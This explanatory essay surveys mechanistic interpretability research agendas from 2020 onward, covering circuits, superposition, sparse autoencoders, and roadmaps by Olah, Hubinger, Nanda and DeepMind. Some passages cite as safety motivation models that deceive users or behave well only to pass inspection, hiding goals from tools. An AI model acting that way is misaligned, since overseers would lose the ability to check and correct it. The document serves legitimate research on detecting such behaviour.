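# Research roadmaps for mechanistic interpretability: how they are made, what they put first and how they have been revised

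## What mechanistic interpretability studies and what a research roadmap decides

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by examining its weights (the numbers that training sets) and its internal activity as it runs. Engineers don't write the procedures inside a language model. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but it doesn't produce a description of how the model works. Researchers in this field try to supply that description, and the usual comparison is with turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Nelson Elhage and colleagues made this comparison in 2021, and the blogger testingthewaters returned to their passage in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) when asking what the field was originally for. At the time, "mechanistic" implied causal analysis, but according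 to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), people now apply it to more or less any work with a model's internals.

A research roadmap is any published agenda, problem list or statement of priorities that sets out what a team or field should work on and why. Interpretability researchers have written many of these since 2020. They disagree about which objects inside a network to study first and, more recently, about whether understanding those objects should be the goal.

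### One sentence inside a language model

After the words "The keys to the cabinet", an English speaker continues with "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Most language models do the same. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) worked out much of how one small open model, Pythia-1B, does this.

Pythia-1B is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It splits the text into tokens (here one per word) and turns each token into a vector of 2,048 numbers, which passes through 16 layers. Each layer has eight attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, for instance from "keys" to "cabinet", the position where the model must predict the next word. The MLP is a block of neurons that processes each position separately.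 Each neuron is a hidden unit that computes one number per position, called its activation. The plural "activations" refers to all the numbers a network computes internally, including vectors. Pythia-1B has 8,192 neurons per layer, or about 131,000 in total.

Neither part of a layer replaces the vector it receives. Both add to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. Researchers say a component "writes to" the stream when it adds a vector, and "reads from" it when its output depends on what earlier components have added.

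Those 2,048 numbers together encode the fact that the subject is plural, but usually no single entry holds it. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and most researchers take it to be a direction in activation space, so that the further a vector lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a direction of this kind for subject number in Gemma 2B, an open Google model. One attention head writes it just before the verb, and the head's output moves in opposite directions along it for plural and singular subjects. Neuron 2069 in the same layer reads the result. It promotes "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and "is" and "has" when it is negative. Similarly, in Pythia-1B, one of the 256 dimensions in the main head's output carries essentially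 all of the head's effect on the verb.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, separates components from features, a distinction that helps with many later disputes. Components, such as neurons and attention heads, are parts of the architecture that anyone can list. Features are hypotheses about which variables the network uses, so researchers have to find and defend them.

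A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Yao and colleagues' circuit for subject-verb agreement has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at "keys" fire strongly on plural nouns. The attention head carries the noun's grammatical number to "cabinet". Eight neurons in the last layers then influence the choice of verb, although some of them push against the correct form.

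The evidence for this comes from interventions. On average, Pythia-1B gives the correct verb a log probability 3.48 higher than the wrong one, which makes it roughly 32 times as likely. To test whether the circuit is necessary, the researchers replaced its activations with their averages over many sentences, which removes the information about the subject of this particular sentence. The gap fell by 78%, to 0.76. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, they ran the singular sentence with the circuit's activations from the plural one. The plural verb became about ten times as likely as the singular verb, and the gap in log probability shifted by 83% as much as it does when the noun itself is changed.

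These are good numbers, but they leave out a lot. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal. The researchers picked a few neurons by hand and acknowledge the judgement calls involved. The circuit also fails when an adverb is added to the template. A strong circuit result in late 2026 therefore covers most of one grammatical rule in a small model.

Two other techniques don't require a circuit. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property. To probe for subject number, a researcher would collect the vectors at "cabinet" from a few hundred sentences, label each one singular or plural, and fit a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that the sign of *w·x + b* gives the label for a new vector *x*. If the probe labels new vectors accurately, the activations contain the information, but this doesn't show that the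 model uses it.

Researchers can partly settle that with a steering vector, a vector *v* that they add to the activations or subtract from them, giving *x + αv*, where α sets the strength. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the number direction they had found with English sentences and added it while Gemma 2B processed Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The predicted verb changed from singular to plural. Subtracting the direction changed plural verbs to singular, and the top predictions other than verbs mostly stayed the same. That may be enough for someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour.

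### What counts as tooling

All of this work needs tools, and roadmaps differ widely in how much effort they give to building them. The most basic tool is software that records a model's activations as it runs and lets the user overwrite them. Researchers outside the big companies also need open models, whose weights anyone can download. Pythia is especially useful because its developers released copies saved throughout training. Yao and colleagues used these copies to find that the model learns agreement within the first 2% of training and that the heads responsible for it change afterwards, with little visible effect on the model's behaviour.

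Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a more specialised tool. An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary and rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few of its entries. Researchers hope that each entry represents a single feature. Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so groups share trained ones, such as Gemma Scope for Google's open models and Llama Scope for Meta's. Benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with an agreed score for comparing methods, also count as tooling.

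Researchers now tend to release new tools together with materials for using them. In *Circuits Updates* in October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved "lens", a linear map for each layer that is used to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. They also released the code, the fitted lenses and an interactive demonstration.

### Five questions for any roadmap

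Every roadmap takes a position, openly or by default, on the following:

1. What is the end goal?
2. By what route does that goal, or progress towards it, lead to some benefit?
3. Into which problems does the work divide?
4. What rule ranks those problems?
5. What evidence would change the ranking?

Researchers' end goals differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the ambitious goal of reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. By that standard the agreement circuit is barely a start, since its 18 neurons presumably do other things in other text and a full account would have to cover them. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's goal is for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning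 AI about as capable as people across the board) to go well. Understanding networks is a means to that goal, so another method that takes less effort will do if it works.

The route from a research goal to its benefits is often called a "theory of change". The DeepMind team's route is short. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research agendas, describes people with interpretability skills using probes and steering vectors to build monitoring and control tools, which would soon help with problems such as hidden goals. The route for full reverse-engineering is longer. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that it would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones, and "perhaps" anticipate those of future models. That last benefit is uncertain but would be large.

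How a roadmap divides the work affects which topics readers find in it. Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* sorts problems mostly by what is being studied, with categories for toy language models, algorithmic tasks, training dynamics, image models and reinforcement learning, as well as one for techniques and tooling. Grammatical agreement fits under Nanda's heading about looking for circuits in the wild, but it might not appear in a list organised by safety problem.

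A roadmap then ranks the problems. The DeepMind team asks which problems matter most for AGI going well and which of those its members are unusually well placed to solve. It wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five. A newcomer might reasonably rank by difficulty instead. One reader of Nanda's list published a *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability*, partly to let people sort the problems by difficulty and partly to help them find collaborators and avoid repeating finished work.

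The question about evidence is the easiest to leave out. The DeepMind team at least lists the beliefs behind its plan, and concedes that a reader who is confident AGI is far away won't share all of its urgency. It also reports that it had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes. They mostly did not, and the team cut back its SAE work after this and other disappointing results. A team that makes no such predictions can treat every poor result as a reason to do more of the same work.

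### Four kinds of document

A team's agenda is written by the people who will do the work, so it commits staff time. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from a long-term programme of full understanding, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Outsiders may disagree with the choice, but the announcement is about as reliable an account of what the team is doing as a roadmap can give.

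Problem lists for newcomers, like Nanda's, are meant to offer problems that someone without a laboratory can start on, so a missing problem may simply be too big. A multi-author review is meant to represent a field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Northeastern University and elsewhere. Because people with rival programmes must all be willing to sign it, such a review is a good guide to their disagreements but probably doesn't rank problems sharply. A funder's call names topics and offers money for proposals. Its ranking takes effect through grants, and researchers who think the ranking is mistaken may apply anyway.

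Some researchers write more than one kind of roadmap. Nanda compiled the newcomers' list and co-authored both the review and the DeepMind agenda. A difference between two roadmaps can therefore reflect a change of mind or just a different audience.

### Why the order of work matters

Research on subject-verb agreement also shows the risk of a field settling on its units early. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for agreement circuits in Pythia-70M, a smaller relative of Pythia-1B, once using SAE features as the units and once using neurons. Fewer than 100 nodes, counting features and the SAEs' error terms, accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Many neurons are polysemantic, each responding to several seemingly unrelated things, so a circuit of 1,500 of them explains little. The leading hypothesis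 for why neurons are polysemantic was superposition, in which networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. On that evidence, it made sense to learn dictionaries of features first and look for circuits afterwards.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model from Meta, and got a different result. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons, after a final matrix has mixed the hidden units together. Arora and colleagues measured the units before the mixing, which alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each unit's influence closed the rest of the gap with SAE features, and about 200 neurons then reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. Much of the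 earlier evidence against neurons on this task therefore came from measuring them at the wrong point.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire draws the much broader conclusion that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, without training a second model to untangle them. Agreement is one narrow task, which is too little evidence for a claim that broad. SAEs may also remain useful in a way that circuit size doesn't measure, since the DeepMind team still values them for finding things in a model that nobody thought to look for.

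Settling the units would still not let researchers read circuits reliably off the weights. Turner and colleagues point out that even with a perfect set of features, a large weight can join two features that never interact on real text, so researchers would see connections that have no effect in practice.

Some tools remain more useful than others when researchers change their unit of analysis. A dictionary is specific to one model and one location in it, and if the field goes back to neurons, much of the money spent on training dictionaries for circuit work will be lost. The agreement benchmark can be used with either unit. Marks and colleagues used it to argue for SAE features, and Arora and colleagues later used it, and built on the same code, to argue for neurons.

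## 2020 to 2022: features, circuits and superposition become the agenda

The agenda that later roadmaps revise began with an essay about an image classifier. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reported what they had learned from thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into the categories of a large labelled collection called ImageNet. The six authors worked at OpenAI. They published in the online journal Distill and invited readers to join the project. Their essay makes three claims:

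1. Features are the basic unit of a neural network, and they correspond to directions in activation space.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features themselves.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The authors called this universality.

Olah and colleagues knew these claims went further than their evidence, but they thought strong claims were worth stating even at the risk of being wrong. They cited as a precedent the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

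### Curves, cats and cars

Their best evidence for the first claim was a family of neurons in an early layer that they called curve detectors. Each one responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. They gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Images optimised to excite one of the neurons contained curves. The photographs that excited it most contained curves at the right angle, and artificial drawings of curves excited it too. As they rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one started.

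The other three arguments came from the weights. The incoming weights implement a recognisable method for finding curves, and the later neurons that use the output detect things like circles and spirals. Finally, the authors set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their explanation, and the result behaved much like the original. This test is the most convincing, because a vague or mistaken explanation probably wouldn't have produced a working copy. The authors still allowed that the neurons might occasionally fire for something else, and they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights.

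For the second claim, they showed some of those weights. The positive weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation lie along a curve, so the later neuron fires when short matching pieces appear at each point. A car detector deeper in the network responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. InceptionV1 also has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. The two pathways inhibit each other, then merge into neurons that respond to heads facing either way.

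Other neurons were much less tidy. One, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It isn't picking up some shape that cats and cars share, since the optimised images show whiskers, fur and shiny bodywork as separate things. The car detector was odder still. The network has a neuron devoted to cars, and in the next layer it spreads that information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues guessed that this saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can usually work out which one was present. They called the phenomenon superposition. (Cammarata, whose 2026 case for going back to neurons reopens the question of how to read this evidence, was the essay's second author.)

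Neurons like 4e:55 are a serious problem for anyone trying to interpret a network's weights. If a neuron that responds to five features feeds another that responds to five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, and nobody can examine those separately.

The evidence for universality was thin, and "Zoom In" called it anecdotal. Curve detectors and another early-layer feature, which marks the boundary between fine and coarse texture, had appeared in four different image networks.

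Each claim implied a kind of work. If features are the basic unit, researchers have to catalogue them, one neuron at a time. If circuits are real, they then have to search the weights between catalogued features for recurring patterns. Universality determines how much of this work they can reuse. If it holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features; otherwise, they would have to pick a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

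The essay also proposed judging interpretability by the standard of natural science, by which someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when a weight changes. Olah and colleagues preferred this to the benchmarks or user studies that other researchers wanted. Claims about circuits can be tested this way, but they cover far less than a claim about a whole model. In a post about *Zoom In*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger welcomed its three claims as concrete and testable enough to build a field on.

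### A funder's call with a distant goal

In October 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy invited proposals for research on aligning AI systems built from large neural networks. Its concern in *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* was that systems more capable than people might acquire undesirable objectives and seek power to achieve them. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021), an index to the request, lists four research directions: measuring risks, improving human feedback, truthful AI and interpretability.

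Olah's part, *Interpretability*, distinguished safety problems that people can anticipate from ones they can't. Testing can find the problems people anticipate, but for the rest software engineers rely on reading code, which they can't do with a neural network. *Interpretability* therefore asked for work that would turn trained networks into algorithms people can understand, so that auditors could catch problems nobody had thought to test for. There was a little evidence that this was possible, because researchers studying CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, had found neurons for religion, pregnancy, mental health and other sensitive attributes, including some that bias audits rarely cover.

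The call has two goals, one much further off than the other. The nearer one, which Olah called aspirational, was to reverse-engineer one modern network completely. A team might show this in any of three ways:

- It could explain every neuron, and show for each one that the explanations of the previous layer, together with the weights, produce the feature it is supposed to detect.
- It could explain every parameter, ideally well enough to predict the effect of changing it.
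- It could write the weights by hand without consulting the original.

Researchers had roughly managed all three for the curve circuits in InceptionV1, which have about 50,000 parameters. They had reverse-engineered about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons, a much larger share than in any other network. The ultimate goal was a general method for understanding networks of any size and sophistication.

Given these goals, Olah would accept only methods that worked on standard networks, could find algorithms nobody expected and had a plausible path to complete understanding. Olah preferred a rigorous account of a narrow part of a model to a looser account of the whole. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response from November 2021, supports this preference and goes slightly further in favouring extremely detailed work on a tiny part of a network. The preference is reasonable if small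 results add up to a broader understanding, but in 2021 nobody knew whether they would.

Olah named three main research directions. The first was to discover more features and circuits, which was low-risk and suited newcomers. The second was to scale the approach to larger models, and Olah said that proposals on this were of particular interest. There was some precedent for making circuits much simpler, since many neurons in the early layers of image networks are rotated copies of one another, and noticing this can simplify a circuit as much as 50-fold.

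The third direction was polysemantic neurons. Olah gave the example of an auditor looking for bias, who has evidence of it if a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, but who would find it hard to know what to conclude if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron. At this stage polysemanticity was one major obstacle among several, and the call encouraged people to keep tracing circuits in the meantime.

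### Where to look and what to copy

InceptionV1 has no attention heads, so researchers couldn't apply the method directly to language models. Two months after the call, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed how to read a transformer's attention heads from its weights. Olah, by then at Anthropic, drafted this paper too. The team began with toy transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs.

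An attention head does two jobs. It decides which earlier positions to look at, and it decides what to carry over from them. Let *xᵢ* be the residual stream vector at the current position and *xⱼ* the vector at an earlier one. The head gives each earlier position a score:

score = *xᵢ*ᵀ *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K *xⱼ*

A function called softmax turns the scores into weights *Aᵢⱼ* that add up to 1. The head then adds this to the current position:

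output = Σⱼ *Aᵢⱼ* *W*_O *W*_V *xⱼ*

Training fixes the four *W* matrices, and they occur only in two pairs, so researchers can study each pair separately. The product *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K, which the paper calls the query-key (QK) circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to. The product *W*_O*W*_V, the output-value (OV) circuit, determines what it copies from them.

In a one-layer model, both products amount to tables of tokens against tokens. The first shows which earlier tokens the current token attends to. The second shows which next tokens become more likely when the head attends to a given earlier token. Together they produce what Elhage and colleagues called skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, a gap, the current token and the predicted next token. One head might learn "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must then also raise the probability of "keep … at mind" and "keep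 … in bay", because the second table depends only on the earlier token, "keep", and not on whether the current token is "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors and could explain them entirely from the weights.

The tables that describe the one-layer model each cover a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each has about 2.5 billion entries. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding the model to understanding a giant linear regression. The model's method is clear, but the tables contain far too much for anyone to hold in mind.

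With two layers, heads can build on each other's output, and the most important result is the induction head. Suppose a text mentions "Harlan Quill" and, some way further on, reaches "Harlan" again. With one token per word, the model predicts "Quill" in the following steps:

1. At "Quill", a head in the first layer looks one position back and writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "Harlan".
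2. At the second "Harlan", a head in the second layer forms a query that amounts to a search for positions preceded by "Harlan".
3. The first "Quill" matches, because of what the earlier head wrote there, so the second head looks at it.
4. The second head copies "Quill" into its output, which makes "Quill" more likely as the next token.

The second head, called the induction head, would be impossible to explain on its own because where it attends depends on information from the first head. Anyone who examined only the first head would see it attend to the previous position for no obvious reason.

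To test this, Elhage and colleagues gave a model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though patterns from ordinary English could not help with that text. The heads' weight matrices also had the mathematical signature of matching and copying. Other researchers later reproduced the general results, but Elhage and colleagues found a software bug that had distorted one diagram. The corrected version shows more interaction between the heads, and two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to several recent tokens. The mechanism still held, but the circuit was more complicated than they had first thought, even in a model this small.

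Induction heads also form in large language models, so the toy models had revealed something general. But the toy models left out MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and interact with many attention heads. The attention circuits were readable largely because their paths start and end at known tokens, whereas the meaning of an MLP neuron isn't known in advance. The team had trouble finding MLP neurons they could interpret and called this a major weakness of the paper.

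"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) suggested that the residual stream holds features in superposition, meaning that it stores more features than it has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers together contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of them have to communicate with later layers through it. But in 2021 nobody had clearly shown that a neural network could store features this way.

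### Two features in one number

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this by training small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input *x* is a list of *n* features. A feature is zero with probability *S*, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into a smaller number of dimensions, *m*, and then recover it:

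*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*) = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*)

ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction that the network uses for feature *i*, and *b* is a list of constants. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the following loss small:

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *Iᵢ* (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)²

Here *Iᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*, included because some features help a real network more than others. For instance, a floppy-ear detector is especially useful to an ImageNet classifier because many of its categories are dog breeds.

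Without the ReLU, the network represents the *m* most important features, each in its own dimension, and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same if the features are always active, but it can store more of them if they are sparse. In an experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network stored two features when the data were dense. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

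Elhage and colleagues explained this as a balance between two terms. For the version without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like this:

*L* ~ Σᵢ *Iᵢ*(1 − ‖*Wᵢ*‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} *Iⱼ*(*Wⱼ*·*Wᵢ*)²

The first term shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second is interference, the error caused by overlap between features. In a linear network, interference always cancels the gain from fitting in an extra feature. The ReLU removes much of it. If only one feature is active and another points the opposite way, the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Interference then matters only when several features are active together, which is rare if they are sparse.

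The smallest case, which can be worked out by hand, has two equally important features and a single dimension to store them in. Each feature is active with probability *p* = 1 − *S*, and its value is then uniform between 0 and 1. Recovering these two independent values from one number depends on their being mostly zero and never negative. *Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, a short tutorial, starts from the reaction that such recovery sounds impossible.

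With *W* = (1, −1) and no constants, the network stores *h* = *x₁* − *x₂* and recovers *x′₁* = ReLU(*h*) and *x′₂* = ReLU(−*h*). If *x₁* is 0.7 and *x₂* is 0, then *h* is 0.7 and the network recovers both values exactly. If only *x₂* is active, *h* is negative and the recovery is again exact. The network makes errors only when both are active. With inputs of 0.7 and 0.2, it stores 0.5 and recovers 0.5 and 0, so each value is off by 0.2, the smaller of the two inputs.

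When both features are active, the squared error is twice the square of the smaller value. That square averages 1/6 for two uniform values, so the squared error averages 1/3. Both features are active with probability *p*², so the expected loss is *p*²/3.

The alternative is to store *x₁* perfectly and always guess the mean of *x₂*, which is *p*/2. The expected loss is then the variance of *x₂*. The mean of *x₂*² is *p*/3, so the loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

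| Probability *p* that a feature is active | Loss when storing both | Loss when storing one and guessing the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |

At *p* = 0.05, storing both features gives an expected loss about 19 times lower than storing only one. The two strategies break even at *p* = 4/7, and above that, collisions are so frequent that the network does better by dropping a feature. The advantage of storing both depends on the ReLU. Without it, the same *W* gives an expected loss of 2*p*/3, or 0.033 at *p* = 0.05, which is about twice the loss from storing only one feature.

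The network has options besides these two strategies. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found an exact solution for the case without constants, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with the paper. The best weights can differ somewhat from (1, −1), and when both features are important and often active, another solution is to give them similar weights and partly confuse them. The broad picture still holds. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this problem with many combinations of sparsity and importance, they found fairly sharp boundaries between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own.

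"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. If it could only store them that way, superposition might matter less to people who study circuits, because the network could in principle unpack its features before using them. The test used a network trained to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 hidden neurons. The straightforward method takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When the inputs were sufficiently sparse, every neuron became highly polysemantic and the network computed useful approximations for more features than it had neurons. The paper suggested that real networks might be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron.

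### Why features moved ahead of circuits

The toy models show that superposition can happen and why training would favour it. They don't show how much of it there is in a real language model, as the paper acknowledges. The data was built with sparse features, so part of the result was assumed. The hypothesis is supported by its prediction that rarer features lead to more polysemantic neurons. This fits InceptionV1, whose later layers detect rarer things and have more of those neurons. It also fits the extremely polysemantic neurons in the first MLP layer of language models. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so the experiments were sound, though Redwood also found that the boundaries between the regimes looked quite different with other activation functions.

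If real networks do work like this, somebody has to solve superposition before circuit analysis can work in general, as Elhage and colleagues concluded. Researchers could understand the circuits in InceptionV1 because they had mostly traced them through neurons with one meaning each. In a network with a lot of superposition, they wouldn't know what the weights connected, and tracing more of them wouldn't help. Olah's call had treated polysemanticity as one problem among several, but less than a year later the other problems depended on solving it.

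*Toy Models of Superposition* also gave a safety reason for solving superposition. To show that a model will never deliberately deceive its users, an auditor needs a complete list of the model's features in order to argue that certain circuits don't exist. Finding some honest circuits isn't enough, since a dishonest one might be somewhere else. The paper therefore defined a solution to superposition as any method that lets researchers list all the features. A solution would also help simpler tools, such as looking for deception by checking whether a model's activations resemble those from known deceptive examples. In superposition unrelated features overlap, so the resemblance can be misleading.

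They described three routes to a solution:

- **Train models without superposition.** In the toy models this was easy. A penalty on the size of the hidden activations got rid of it, at the price of a higher loss. For a language model the price could be very high, because it knows about many things that come up less than once in a million tokens and superposition lets it store them cheaply. The authors had some hope for mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network on each token and so can afford more neurons.
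- **Leave the model alone and find its features afterwards.** This means learning a list of directions longer than the number of dimensions, with only a few active at once, a standard problem known as sparse coding. It does no harm to the model's performance. However, nobody knows in advance how long the list should be, and for a large model it might have to be a thousand or more times longer than the number of neurons.
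- **Combine the two.** Developers could train models with less superposition, and researchers could then extract the remaining features more easily.

All three looked very difficult for large models. The field mostly took the second route, with sparse autoencoders.

The lack of a precise definition of "feature" weakens the case for putting features first, because it is hard to list every feature without knowing exactly what counts as one. *Toy Models of Superposition* used toy models whose true features were known, but for real networks it considered three definitions and found none satisfactory. If any function of the input counts as a feature, the word is too broad to be useful. If features are properties that people can understand, a model can't have any that are new to science. The paper settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged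 that this definition was slightly circular.

Researchers found induction heads before anyone had solved superposition, so some circuits were evidently within reach, at least those made mainly of attention heads. Elhage and colleagues answered that an account limited to a narrow range of text can't support claims about a model's safety in general. Whether that justifies putting features first depends on the goal, since guarantees about a whole model require the full list of features, but explaining a particular behaviour may not.

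### Hubinger's tree

By 2022 the field had an ultimate goal and an obstacle to start on, but little description of the stages in between. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) proposed arranging those stages as a tech tree, a chart used in strategy games to show which inventions require simpler ones first. The tree has eight levels, ordered by three distinctions.

The first distinction is between inspecting a finished model and understanding when and why particular features emerge during training. The second is between best-case and worst-case transparency. Best-case tools explain some parts of a model, probably the ones that are easiest to explain, while worst-case tools must miss nothing important. The third is whether the model is deceptive, since a model that behaves well only to pass inspection is much harder to check.

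The most demanding tools are also "robust to training", which means they stay accurate even when developers train the model on their output. In the example from *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, a tool reveals that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers train the model until the tool no longer detects this. If the tool is robust, the model has stopped caring about gold coins; otherwise, it may care as much as before in a way the tool can't detect. The lowest level of the tree is best-case inspection, and the highest is worst-case transparency that is robust to training and works on deceptive models.

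On this scale, the curve circuits and induction heads belong at the bottom. A complete list of features would be a large step towards worst-case inspection, but only of a finished model, and neither the 2021 nor the 2022 Anthropic paper offered a method for the levels above that. The tree shows how far apart these goals are, but it is less useful for choosing a project because it orders them by difficulty and gives little guidance on which experiments lead from one to the next. It also doesn't account for changes in the models themselves, so a team could climb several levels on a small image network and have to start again near the bottom with a large language model.

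## 2022 to 2023: problem lists for newcomers and the first objections

Hubinger's tree showed how far the field had to go, but students who wanted to help still needed experiments to run. In December 2022 Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts meant to supply about two hundred of them. Nanda had worked on transformer circuits with Olah at Anthropic, but by the time of a podcast interview with Filan (2023) was working independently and producing material to help the field grow.

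### How Nanda chose the problems

Nanda chose the problems that beginners could most easily make progress on, and warned that many important ones weren't concrete enough to include. Each of the nine categories has its own post, which explains why the area matters, gives practical advice and lists problems graded from A to D. Someone who has learned the basics should need a few days to two weeks for an A problem, and several weeks or more for a B problem. C problems are harder or vaguer and might fill a two- or three-month internship. D problems are ambitious ideas that still need a lot of planning.

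Nanda also starred the most exciting problems, purely by personal taste. The list now had two rankings, and neither measured how much a solution would help with safety. Nanda's safety reason for the work as a whole was that a capable model that is deceiving its users may behave exactly like a genuinely helpful one, so people could tell the two apart only by examining their internals. Algorithmic problems, such as studying how a tiny transformer sorts lists, are far removed from that concern. Nanda justified them mainly as practice and as a way to test methods where the right answer is known.

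The list came with tools. TransformerLens, Nanda's software library for recording and overwriting the activations of GPT-style models, includes twelve toy language models with one to four layers. Nanda's website Neuroscope shows the text that most strongly activates each neuron in several models. A student could copy an existing notebook, change the model's name and start work without training a model.

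### Addition on a clock face

Many of the algorithmic problems extend Nanda's study of grokking. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and seems to stop improving, then after much more training abruptly starts to get new examples right. Nanda studied this in a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

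The network had learned to solve this with trigonometry. On a clock with 12 hours, the method works as follows:

1. Turn each number into an angle. Nine becomes α = 270° and five becomes β = 150°.
2. Combine their sines and cosines to get those of the sum, for example with cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
3. Give each possible answer, with its own angle γ, the score cos(α + β − γ). The sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, so the answer two gets the maximum score of 1.

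The answer three, at 90°, scores 0.87. With a modulus of 100, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. The network deals with this by adding up scores from several frequencies, each of which moves the angles round the circle at a different speed.

Nanda then followed this circuit through training. It had formed gradually while the network appeared to make no progress, and performance jumped when the network removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with it. One of the A problems is to repeat the analysis for modular subtraction, which is an easy start because only the signs change: cos(α − β) = cos α cos β + sin α sin β. Nanda guessed that the trigonometry wouldn't carry over to other tasks, but the approach was worth copying. A researcher finds the smallest network that shows a puzzling behaviour, works out how it does so and then checks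 the explanation in other networks.

A second group of problems builds on a circuit that Redwood Research had found in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Given a sentence that introduces John and Mary and then stops at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". About 25 attention heads account for most of this behavior. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name. If researchers delete an important name mover, a later head does the copying instead. The damage from deleting a head is therefore a poor measure of its importance, which is a problem for anyone who uses deletion to decide what belongs in a circuit. Two A problems are to find out whether the heads earlier in the circuit have backups too, and whether the same circuit forms in similar models trained at Stanford.

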